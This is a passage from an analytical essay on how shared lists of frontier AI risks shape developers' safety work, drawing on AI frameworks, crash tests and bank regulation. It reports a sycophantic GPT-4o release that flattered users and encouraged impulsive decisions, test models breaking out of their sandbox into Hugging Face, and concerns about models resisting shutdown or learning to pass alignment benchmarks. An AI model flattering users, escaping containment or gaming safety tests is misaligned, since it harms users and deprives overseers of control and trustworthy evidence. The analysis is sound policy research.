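OpenAI states the first two filters in its five criteria, which include "measurable" and "severe." The other two filters concern motives, and comparing documents cannot show how much those motives influenced a company. The filters also overlap. A risk that nobody can measure is hard to audit, so evidence for one filter will often look like evidence for the other.

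Maynard's account only partly supports the claim about shared criteria. He blames the way companies define risk, and he finds that they describe manipulation fluently where the law compels disclosure but mostly leave it out of the frameworks they choose for themselves. If he is right, official lists reduce neglect, but only of the risks they name. The EU Code only asks companies to consider concentration of power, so that risk does not benefit in the same way.

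After OpenAI took persuasion off its list of risks in April 2025, it still had responses to persuasion, but it could change them at its discretion. These responses had no published thresholds or advance commitments, and no versioned record that outsiders could compare from year to year. Even if OpenAI worked just as hard on persuasion as before, outsiders had lost most of their means of checking.

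### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind added manipulation, the category that OpenAI had dropped, to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. The first two versions had left it out; *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter Frontier Risk, dates them to May 2024 and February 2025. The third version introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

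This seems at first to count against premise 3, because a developer chose to address a risk that OpenAI had recently dropped. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained the change by citing the developer's own research on how generative AI manipulates people, and did not mention the EU or any law.

The timing makes this explanation look incomplete. The EU published the final Code in July 2025, and Google DeepMind adopted the Code's name for the risk two months later. In the same update, it extended its framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, almost exactly the Code's definition of loss of control. Google DeepMind very probably had the Code in mind. Both explanations can be true, since a company that already has research on a risk can easily add it to a framework once a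 regulator asks.

Google DeepMind, too, has tested for manipulation as well as naming it as a risk. A representative told Axios that the company had built a new set of evaluations that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026 the company described a study of this kind (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a condition without AI or to one of two in which the model received explicit or less explicit steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and observed what participants did. They wanted to know both how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it.

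These experiments weaken the argument from technical difficulty because they show that a developer can test some aspects of manipulation on people, though changing attitudes in a study is very different from changing an election. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the manipulation level exploratory and says that research on it is at an early stage. That edition also added a lower warning level for CBRN and misalignment, covering harm that is significant but not severe. It did not add one for manipulation or cyber-attacks.

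| Date | Document | How it treats persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | Tracked, with a scale from low to critical |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Removed; left to usage rules and misuse investigations |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Added, with one critical capability level |
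| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Kept, with the level labelled exploratory |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Named for the EU and California; no tiers |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle slow-acting harm differently. OpenAI's criteria exclude harms that build up gradually if people can still remedy them. Google DeepMind also observes that manipulation does its damage more slowly and that society can defend itself. It uses this as a reason not to demand very costly security for models capable of manipulation, but it keeps the risk on its list. The two companies reached different decisions from much the same facts and the same European list, so the list alone cannot explain how much either does about such harm.

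### An agreeable model that nobody had tested for agreeableness

The persuasion case is mainly about documents, but an episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows more of how a developer decides what to test. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a small effect on each could add up to a lot of harm.

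OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail. The checks that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how models answered questions about suicide and health, and it checked models that might be at the frontier for severe risks such as cyber-attacks and bioweapons. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

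OpenAI conceded that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked. This is the clearest statement by a frontier developer that tracked risks got better treatment than untracked ones. It supports premise 3 only loosely, because the list of tracked risks was OpenAI's own, and no overseer could then require it to test for any of them.

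The account also does not suggest that testing for bioweapons had taken staff away from work on sycophancy. Commercial measures misled OpenAI. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had measured the users' approval but not the testers' unease, and it released the model.

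As in Holmstrom's BP example, a commercial goal crowded out safety, rather than one safety concern crowding out another. If commercial measures usually cause most of the harm, removing the shared criteria would not help people who become dependent on a chatbot. It might hurt them, if a company's testing staff have influence because of those criteria.

The other explanations also have some merit. Sycophancy is harder to define than a correct answer about a virus, because an evaluator has to decide when warmth becomes flattery. OpenAI also said that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. That is a plausible reason for being late, but it is weaker because the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

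OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. Later in 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. No shared list of frontier risks required this. Existing research on emotional reliance presumably made those tests quicker to add, so it matters whether developers fund research on unlisted risks before they need it.

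OpenAI started withdrawing the model only about three days after its full release, because users could see the problem and complained. An unlisted risk can gain attention quickly when users notice it and object. But people who slowly become dependent on a chatbot may not recognise the harm, and may even rate the conversations highly.

### Agents that reached outside their tests

Two months before its models broke into Hugging Face during tests, OpenAI wrote that the processes in its Frontier Governance Framework applied to models it had deployed externally. They applied to internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight.

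OpenAI had covered the testing stage, though thinly. The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses a model with "high" cyber capability on a large scale internally, and safeguards during development for the most dangerous models. In 2026 OpenAI named the sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted outside connections, as one of its security measures. OpenAI had therefore described the right measure, at least in outline, but the sandbox did not contain the models, and a better list of categories would not have changed that.

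Other incidents were similar. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that afterwards, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at new products for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

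Giving up weeks of training is a serious sacrifice for a company in a race, and it is better evidence of effort than a new paragraph in a framework. It also shows that developers respond to incidents as well as to lists of risks. Overseers may still have had some influence, since a developer that has just broken into another company's systems has good reason to expect new rules. The companies may also have learned that the risk was greater than they had thought, and moved it up a ranking they sincerely based on severity.

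Where the resources came from matters for premise 4. The pauses took time from training more capable models, not from work on other risks. In the earlier example with 100 units of effort, the safety budget grew by drawing on the rest of the business. But engineers who build secure test environments are scarce, and some of those who worked on containment that summer may have left other safety projects to do it. The announcements of the pauses are not enough to tell whether this happened.

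Incidents are also an unreliable substitute for a list of risks, because some risks give no early warning that outsiders would notice. A model that gains access to another company's servers leaves traces, and that company has reason to object. But if someone at an AI developer secretly altered a model's instructions to gain political power, the first visible sign might come too late to act on.

Although the shared criteria cover loss of control, Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to score well. A developer could therefore put far more effort into this risk and have little to show an overseer for it. In the multitask model, a score this noisy provides only a weak incentive,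 so listing loss of control may increase efforts to reduce that risk less than listing biological weapons does for theirs.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Evidence from individual episodes depends on which episodes became public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey by the MIT FutureTech team that also ran the expert survey on the severity of AI risks. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by stock-market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The team recorded which of 24 risks each company acknowledged in its annual report and in other documents about AI, where these existed. A language model coded 539 documents, and people checked every result.

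Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The risk companies acknowledged most often was discrimination (41%), followed by weapons and cyber-attacks (35%). Of the 13 companies that developed general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values.

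This fits poorly with a simple version of premise 3. The EU's list includes loss of control, which is close to misalignment, but not discrimination. If developers' attention simply followed the shared criteria for frontier AI, the figures should be reversed. Companies probably respond to many overseers, and may be following an older list of risks. Discrimination was illegal in many countries long before language models existed, and investors and journalists ask about it.

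The figures also measure only whether a company mentions a risk, which takes only a sentence, so they miss any work a company may do on risks it never mentions. The sample is small, at thirteen developers, and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not on the stock market. Most of the documents date from early 2026, when California's law had only just come into force, or earlier. The study is therefore a poor guide to frontier developers' safety teams.

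Saeri and colleagues compared how often companies acknowledged each risk with how severe experts had judged it to be. They found no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.16, with a margin of error from −0.54 to 0.28). None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. If companies acknowledge the risks they consider most severe, they rank severity very differently from the experts.

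Saeri and colleagues suggest that when companies choose what to report, they include what could hurt their own finances and leave out costs that fall on markets, institutions and the public. A discrimination lawsuit costs a company money, whereas the company may gain from power centralisation. Companies would then leave power centralisation out of their reports even if nobody had ever written a list of frontier risks, so its absence cannot count as evidence that such lists crowd out other risks.

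The study found that the 100 largest companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge an AI risk if experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. Each additional point on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. But companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts held them responsible for addressing.

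### Staff, computing time and spending

Saeri and colleagues also tried to record what companies did about each risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail to link a measure to a particular risk, so the researchers could not report those links as planned.

The frontier developers' documents are more specific about risks, but barely more specific about resources. OpenAI commits to "investing" in tests for its research categories, and Google DeepMind says it will continue to invest in understanding manipulation, but neither gives an amount. Neither company's framework breaks down staff, computing time or money by risk. Outsiders can see whether a test exists, which studies the company chooses to publish, and sometimes whether a bad result can block a release. These are signs that some work is going on, but they do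 not show how much, or what the company gave up to do it.

Even if a developer published such figures, few people would be able to check them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and found independent oversight largely absent. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, though a company may have auditors that its framework does not mention. Only Anthropic's framework described in detail anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. The assessment also found that the frameworks leave companies wide discretion, which limits what outsiders can judge before a risk materialises.

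This lack of data affects premise 4 most. The short paragraph on manipulation in OpenAI's 2026 framework could reflect the work of two people or fifty. If fifty people did the work, they might have been new hires or come from the team that studied emotional reliance.

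## What changes when every overseer uses the same list

Premise 5 concerns how neglect is distributed across developers, which can matter even if the total amount stays the same. If five developers each overlook a different risk, four are still working on each of those risks, whereas if all five overlook the same risk, none of them is working on it.

### Three overseers and ten risks

Suppose there are ten equally serious risks and three overseers, each with enough staff to check four. If all three use the same list, they check four risks three times each and leave six unchecked.

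Now suppose each overseer independently picks its four risks at random. Each overseer misses a given risk with probability 0.6, so all three miss it with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. On average, about 2.2 of the ten risks go unchecked.

| Overseers checking a risk | Number of risks, identical lists | Average number of risks, random lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2.2 |
| One | 0 | 4.3 |
| Two | 0 | 2.9 |
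| Three | 4 | 0.6 |

The drawback of this wider coverage is that most of the checked risks get only one check. How much that matters depends on how reliable each check is. Suppose there is one hidden flaw in each risk area, and a single check finds it half the time. Three independent checks would find it 87.5% of the time, so overseers with identical lists would find 3.5 of the ten flaws on average. With random lists they would find 4.9, because checking a new risk is more likely to reveal an undiscovered flaw than checking the same risk a third time.

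But overseers who share a list can also share the work, which can reverse the result. Suppose that by pooling their staff they can build tests that find a flaw 90% of the time. They would then find an average of 3.6 flaws in their four risks, while overseers with random lists would find about 3.2 if their separate checks succeed only 30% of the time. Pooling finds more flaws whenever a separate check would succeed less than about 35% of the time. That seems plausible for a risk such as an AI helping someone culture a virus, where few institutes can hire the specialists a good test needs.

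Random choice is also a bad method when some risks are much worse than others. If four of the ten are far graver than the rest, a shared list can contain exactly those four, while three random lists together miss at least one of them about two times in three. Real overseers would not choose at random, and three who coordinated to choose different risks could cover all ten with two checks to spare. Overseers can therefore avoid identical lists and still coordinate. Those with identical lists cover fewer risks, and they mostly repeat each other's checks unless they use the overlap to build better tests.

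### Five developers and one risk

The same kind of arithmetic applies to developers. Suppose each of five developers has a 0.3 chance of neglecting a given risk. They may decide independently, or they may all follow the same list, in which case either all of them neglect the risk or none do.

| | Developers decide independently | Developers act together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who neglect the risk | 1.5 | 1.5 |
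| Chance that all five neglect it | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least one neglects it | 0.83 | 0.3 |

The average amount of neglect is the same in both columns, so it doesn't show the difference between them. Acting together is much worse than acting independently when one careful developer would protect everyone. If one company finds a way to detect that long conversations are making users dependent on a chatbot, and publishes it, the other four can copy it. People lose that protection only if all five companies neglect the risk. The chance of this is about one in 400 if the companies act independently, and three in ten if they act together.

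It can be better for developers to act together when one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If a model breaks out of one company's test environment and attacks a power grid, careful work at the other four companies does not help. The chance that at least one of the five has neglected containment is 83% if they decide independently, but 30% if they all make the same choice.

Many harms fit neither description. A chatbot that harms only its own users does the same expected damage in both columns. But if all five chatbots have the same fault, a worried parent has no safer one to switch to, and researchers have no better product to compare them with.

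The benefit of acting together also depends on not yet knowing what the list contains, because that benefit comes from the 70% of cases in which all five developers take care. Once overseers publish a list that omits a risk, the benefit is gone for that risk. For example, if every developer follows a list that omits the risk of a model helping a small group seize a government, the chance that at least one neglects it is 100%, which is worse than the 83% for independent decisions. This is true even though a common list seems safer for such a risk, since a single developer's model might be enough for disaster.

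Real developers follow a list only some of the time. Suppose they all act together one time in ten and otherwise decide independently. The chance that all five neglect the risk is then about 3%, roughly 13 times what it would be if they always decided independently, so a small amount of common behaviour removes much of the protection that comes from having several developers. The chance that at least one neglects the risk falls only slightly, from 83% to 78%.

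### The passenger side of the car

American crash tests are a real case of a whole industry facing the same check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, rates new vehicles as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 1995 it introduced a moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2012 nearly every model did well. But according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), crashes at the front corner still made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated vehicles.

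IIHS therefore added a small-overlap test in 2012. Only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier, so the impact bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. At first about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating.

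IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good passenger-side rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's passenger side caved in by up to 13 inches more than its driver's side had, and the door came open.

"One in seven" slightly overstates the neglect, because in three of the SUVs the structure held up about equally well on both sides. One of these, the Buick Encore, missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. The other four SUVs, from Toyota, Nissan, Subaru and Mazda, had much weaker passenger sides. The Subaru and the Mazda looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used thicker or stronger material on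 only the driver's side. The shared test thus left the same gap at four of the seven manufacturers, though the other three largely avoided it.

IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. Both would have earned good ratings. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed to tests in countries where the driver sits on the right as a reason. A manufacturer that sells one design worldwide has to protect the left side for American testers and the right side for testers elsewhere. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so nobody was checking the right side in that kind of crash.

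The RAV4 is the most informative vehicle in the study for premise 5. It protected its passenger well in the crash that overseers tested from both sides, but poorly in the crash that a single overseer tested from one side. The company and model were the same in both crashes, so general indifference to passengers cannot explain the difference.

Lack of time might explain the gap, since manufacturers had had two decades to redesign their vehicles for the moderate-overlap test and only four years for the newer one. Meier (2016), in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, quotes Toyota as saying that it improved the driver's side immediately instead of waiting to re-engineer both, and that vehicles on its new platforms, beginning with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both sides. If so, Toyota was fixing the passenger side before anyone rated it. The Tucson,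 the one SUV with a good result, was also the newest design in the group. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so part of the gap was a delay that the overseer had accepted.

Later results fit both explanations. In October 2017 IIHS launched a passenger-side rating and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none of the 13 cars in the first group had a marginal or poor structure. Mueller thought some manufacturers had responded to the 2016 warning that such a rating might come, because many of the cars had passenger airbags that seemed designed for it. But the cars were also newer than the SUVs tested earlier and belonged to a different class. *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) reports that five of seven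 more small SUVs were rated good, one marginal and one poor. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Manufacturers could strengthen the passenger side at less cost during a redesign, and tests abroad gave them a reason to do so for one kind of crash but not the other. Mueller's explanation is based on two vehicles, and nobody seems to have tested it on more.

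A one-sided fix was still worth having. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared death rates among drivers in police-reported frontal crashes. After controlling for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash, they found that drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. Drivers of acceptable vehicles were 11% less likely to die, and drivers of marginal ones 5%, though the 5% difference could be due to chance. Federal crash records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covers all frontal crashes, and the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

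In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate that the driver-side test had saved about 3,600 lives by 2024 and the passenger-side test about 185. IIHS is evaluating its own program here, and its estimates control for much less than the 2023 study did. They also can't be used to work out how many passengers died because the second test came five years after the first, since passenger seats are often empty and newer vehicles take years to replace older ones on the road. Nobody has published a separate study of how well the passenger-side test works.

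Nothing in the case suggests that passengers became less safe than before 2012. Manufacturers seem to have put extra work into the driver's side and left the passenger side much as it was. That supports premise 3 and, for four manufacturers, the idea of a common gap, but it is not crowding out. Passengers missed an improvement they could have had at the same time as drivers. This loss was not trivial, since more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014 alone.

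People in the back seat waited longer for safety improvements. The original moderate-overlap test used a single dummy, in the driver's seat. The institute added one behind the driver only in 2022, to encourage similar progress there (IIHS, 2025). That was 27 years after the programme began, even though IIHS updates its tests often.

### What overseers gain by sharing

The study of driver deaths was possible because every vehicle had hit the same kind of barrier at the same speed. If each manufacturer had chosen its own test, nobody could have compared the ratings, let alone linked them to deaths. AI overseers will eventually need to know whether developers with better test results have fewer incidents. They can find out only if several developers have taken the same test.

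Common criteria also cost companies less to follow. Lehmann (2017) collects complaints from finance about conflicting national rules. In one letter, three Asian regulators warned an American agency that its planned rules for cross-border trading in swaps, a type of derivative, could fragment the market and create a compliance burden for companies and regulators.

For an AI developer, that burden falls partly on scarce safety staff. Suppose three overseers each want a test for biological weapons in their own format, and each version takes 20 weeks of a specialist's time, or 60 weeks in total. One common format would take 20 weeks, leaving the specialist 40 weeks for other work, which could include an unlisted risk. Sharing a test can therefore reduce the crowding out that premise 4 describes, though managers might use the 40 weeks to bring the release forward instead.

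A common test can also let an overseer assess more products with the same staff. IIHS accepts video and data from manufacturers that run the passenger-side test to its protocol, and audits them by repeating some of the tests. This lets it rate more vehicles than it would have time to crash itself. The arrangement only works because manufacturers know exactly which test to run, but that knowledge also lets them strengthen only the side of a car that is tested.

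### Banks that followed the same rules

Bank regulators have argued for years about whether countries should share criteria. The Basel Accords, which a committee of central bankers and supervisors first agreed in 1988, set how much capital a bank must hold, with more required for assets the committee considered riskier. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

*Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) argues that these common rules helped turn an American housing problem into a global crisis in 2008. Before the crisis, a bank needed $80 in capital for a $1,000 business loan, $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, and only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities. The $40 behind one mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities. Banks across the world had the same reason to buy them, and when American borrowers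 began to default, banks in many countries were in trouble at once.

Romano supports this by comparing banks with institutions outside the Basel rules. On average, banks held more of the securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and their holdings were more concentrated. The comparison is suggestive, though banks differ from pension funds in many other ways.

She also points to a conflict between the safety of one bank and the safety of all of them. A prudent bank spreads its money over many assets, but if every bank spreads it in the same way, a large shock to some of those assets hurts them all. Similarly, AI developers could all rank risks in the same sensible way and leave nobody in the industry working on the fifth.

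Romano would keep the Basel rules but let countries apply to depart from them. A country might, for example, replace the risk weights with a simple borrowing limit that treats all assets alike, and require banks to issue a certain kind of debt. Other members would review the proposal and monitor its effects. In her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, they would also disallow a departure that turned out to increase the risk to the global system. She accepts that diversity has drawbacks and would not prevent every crisis, but argues that its benefits could well outweigh them, chiefly because a regulator's mistake would affect fewer banks.

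There are good reasons to doubt how much of the damage came from sharing the same rules. Romano concedes that banks may copy one another without any rules, because a manager who makes the same mistake as every rival is harder to blame, and a government is more likely to rescue many failing banks than one. She replies that the low capital requirements gave banks an obvious choice to converge on. Like Romano, Charles Goodhart, of Goodhart's law, wanted more variety. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) criticised the post-crisis Basel rules for ignoring how alike banks had become. But they expected banks to grow alike even without regulation, as *Appreciating diversity* recounts.

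The US case also weakens the argument. When the crisis began there, the United States was only starting to adopt the second Basel accord. But its regulators had already issued their own rule that, much like the accord, let banks use credit ratings to decide how much capital to hold against these securities. Different overseers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence, and here they all trusted the rating agencies.

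The Basel mistake also differs slightly from the kind premise 5 describes. Regulators had default risk on their list but underestimated it for one class of asset. The nearest equivalent in AI would be every overseer using the same poor test for a listed risk. Romano observes that regulators before 2008 watched individual banks rather than the system as a whole. That is closer to a missing category, but she does not show that banks neglected system-wide risks because the rules left them out.

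### Lenient overseers

Ringe (2016), in *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets*, sets out the main reply to Romano's argument. Every country benefits from financial stability whether or not it helps maintain it. A country that attracts banks with lax rules gains jobs and revenue, while much of the damage from a failed bank falls on people abroad. This is like the case of the five developers in which one careless party is enough for disaster, except that here the careless party is a government.

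Companies do seem to look for such governments. Houston, Lin and Ma, in *Regulatory arbitrage and international bank flows*, found strong evidence that banks had moved funds to markets with fewer regulations. The pattern was stronger where the receiving country was developed and strongly protected property and creditors, so lax rules were not the only attraction. Ringe also describes how, after the financial crisis, the US Congress abolished a notoriously lax regulator of savings and loan associations and moved about 600 of them to another agency. Within a year, 35 had tried to escape the new agency's oversight. Many of the small associations said the agency was equipped only for big banks. That may be true, but companies looking for an easier regulator would give the same reason.

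Ringe does not conclude that all countries need identical rules. He reports that Switzerland and the UK chose capital standards well above the common ones, and he cites World Bank research covering 1998 to 2006, which found that harmonised capital standards had not made banking systems more stable. The reply to Romano is therefore a good argument for a common minimum, but a much weaker one for having every overseer apply identical standards.

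It is unclear how far frontier developers could shop for lenient overseers. A company that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act wherever its headquarters are. It has more freedom over where it trains and tests models, and some of the worst accidents could happen during training or testing. The threat to leave may matter more than leaving. Ringe notes that HSBC had reviewed where to base its headquarters every few years since 1992 and never moved, yet governments worried about such threats when they wrote their rules.

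### A common test without a common boundary

Most of the benefits of shared criteria come from using the same test for the same risk, or from a minimum that applies everywhere. These benefits don't require every overseer to leave out the same risks. Two institutes could run an identical test for biological weapons while one also examined emotional dependence on chatbots and the other examined secret changes to a model's instructions. Their results on the common test would still be comparable, and neither institute would be more lenient on the risks they both covered.

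The overseers of frontier AI have so far agreed on the names of several risks but share few tests. They may therefore all miss the same risks, while getting only part of the comparability and savings that would justify a shared list. Extra lists would add work for developers, though. If the number of safety staff doesn't grow, meeting the demands of five overseers with different concerns could leave nobody free to notice a risk that none of the overseers had thought of.

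Developers do not appear to all make the same choices. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Industry-wide neglect probably falls between the two columns for the five developers, which is still enough to make it much more likely that everyone misses the same risk.

Giving each overseer a different list could help even when developers all neglect a risk because no customer will pay them to address it. Different lists would not remove that cause, but a developer that sells one model worldwide may address a risk if just one important market checks for it. If Mueller is right, American passengers benefited in this way from crash tests in countries that drive on the left.

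## Rules that could keep developers working on unlisted risks

When overseers tripled the reward for the listed risk, the developer with 100 units of effort went from an even split to spending 90 on the listed risk and 10 on unlisted work. Overseers could reverse this by cutting the reward again, but that would weaken protection against the biological and cyber-attacks they wrote the list to prevent. They could instead raise the reward for unlisted work, but naming a risk in order to reward work on it puts that risk on the list. Six kinds of rule might get around this problem, though most of the support for them comes from argument and from other fields.

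### A duty to look for further risks

The EU Code already requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, so a company that skips the search breaks its commitments even if no official can say which risk it missed. But a company has an incentive to look briefly and rule out further risks, because it must fully assess any that it accepts as systemic.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so the duty has had little time to change what companies do. OpenAI's public summary of its European framework doesn't show how hard the company looked for a fifth risk. It would be better evidence if a signatory added a risk of its own, or if an official sent back an assessment because the search wasn't thorough enough.

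The search could easily become a formality. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. He infers that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company may promise less in a document that a state can enforce. Either way, an official who reads only the legal document may learn little about the company's actual search.

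Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends companies' early voluntary commitments while admitting that they were often vague and poorly justified. To tell whether a framework is a living document or a formality, he suggests that critics look instead at how often the company revises it and whether the company lists open questions and eventually resolves them. The second sign is better for an open-ended duty, because frequent revision can also remove risks from a list, as OpenAI's did with persuasion in 2025.

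Overseers can also compare the risks that companies identify. If four developers identify emotional dependence as a systemic risk and the fifth does not, an official can ask the fifth why. Comparison doesn't reveal a risk that all five have missed, so overseers also need information from outside the companies.

Incident reports are one source of evidence about unlisted risks. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and her co-authors describe California's law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They recommend that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they consider how those reports are sorted an important design choice. That choice matters for unlisted risks. If officials define a reportable incident by the categories already on the list, the reports will mostly cover risks that are already listed.

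The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go further. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for mandatory reporting of near misses as well as incidents, and for protected channels for whistleblowers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee would also require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. A chatbot that people began to use for intimate advice would then need a new assessment, even if the model itself had not changed.

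*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as businesses instead of regulating particular models or uses. American law already does this in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly. An overseer of the whole company could ask about training, internal use and staffing, none of which is a property of a released model. Developers would have to answer these questions, but someone would still have to decide which risks to ask about.

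ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants due diligence against unacceptable risks to human rights across the whole AI supply chain, with stricter duties where a company's role or the risk is more serious. That would cover privacy and discrimination, which the frontier lists mostly leave out. It would also leave companies and officials arguing about what "unacceptable" means.

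### Drawing a risk at random

An overseer can surprise a developer with the date of a check or with its subject. An unannounced date makes the check harder to game. If the schedule for American air monitors had been secret, polluters could not have timed their cleaner days to match it. To reward work on unlisted risks, however, the overseer has to keep developers from knowing the subject in advance, for example by drawing it from the MIT AI Risk Repository. According to Saeri and colleagues, this database sorts the risks in 74 existing frameworks into 24 types.

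Suppose the prospect of such a check doubles the reward for unlisted work while the listed reward stays tripled. With rewards in a ratio of 3 to 2 and square-root returns, the developer puts about 69% of its effort into the listed risk and 31% into the unlisted one. Protection against the unlisted risk rises from 3.2 to 5.5, while protection against the listed risk falls from 9.5 to 8.3. Total protection rises from 12.6 to 13.9.

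Doubling the reward for work on an unlisted risk would take frequent surprise checks. If two-thirds of the listed reward comes from a check the developer knows will happen, and a surprise check carries the same stakes, the unlisted risk needs a 50% chance of being checked in each round for its reward to double. With a 10% chance, its reward rises by only a fifth and the split moves to 86/14.

If an overseer drew two of the 24 types of risk at random each year, each type would have a one-in-twelve chance of being checked. To double the reward, the overseer would have to raise the stakes of every surprise check to six times the usual level. A heavy penalty for failing a test that nobody could prepare for would look unfair, and a developer might gamble that a given risk would not be drawn. Several of the 24 types, such as competitive dynamics, also have no usable test.

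A random audit of records avoids some of these problems. The overseer would pick a risk and ask who works on it, what they have found and what result would delay a release. A developer could prepare for those questions without knowing which risk the overseer would pick, and the answers would begin to supply the missing figures on staff and computing time. But the overseer would need a legal right to ask. Britain's AI Security Institute now depends on companies' cooperation, and *Guardrails for Growth* lists the lack of statutory power to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

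### Overseers who look for different things

Overseers cover more risks between them if their lists differ, but separate overseers may still write similar lists if they employ the same kind of people.

Gaikwad therefore argues for evaluators who work in different settings from the developers. His main precedent is cryptography, where for about two decades academics judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that it came from faulty implementation, installation mistakes and human procedures that thieves could exploit, and almost never from breaking the codes. Researchers with other backgrounds later found further attacks, such as recovering a secret key by timing a device or measuring the current it drew.

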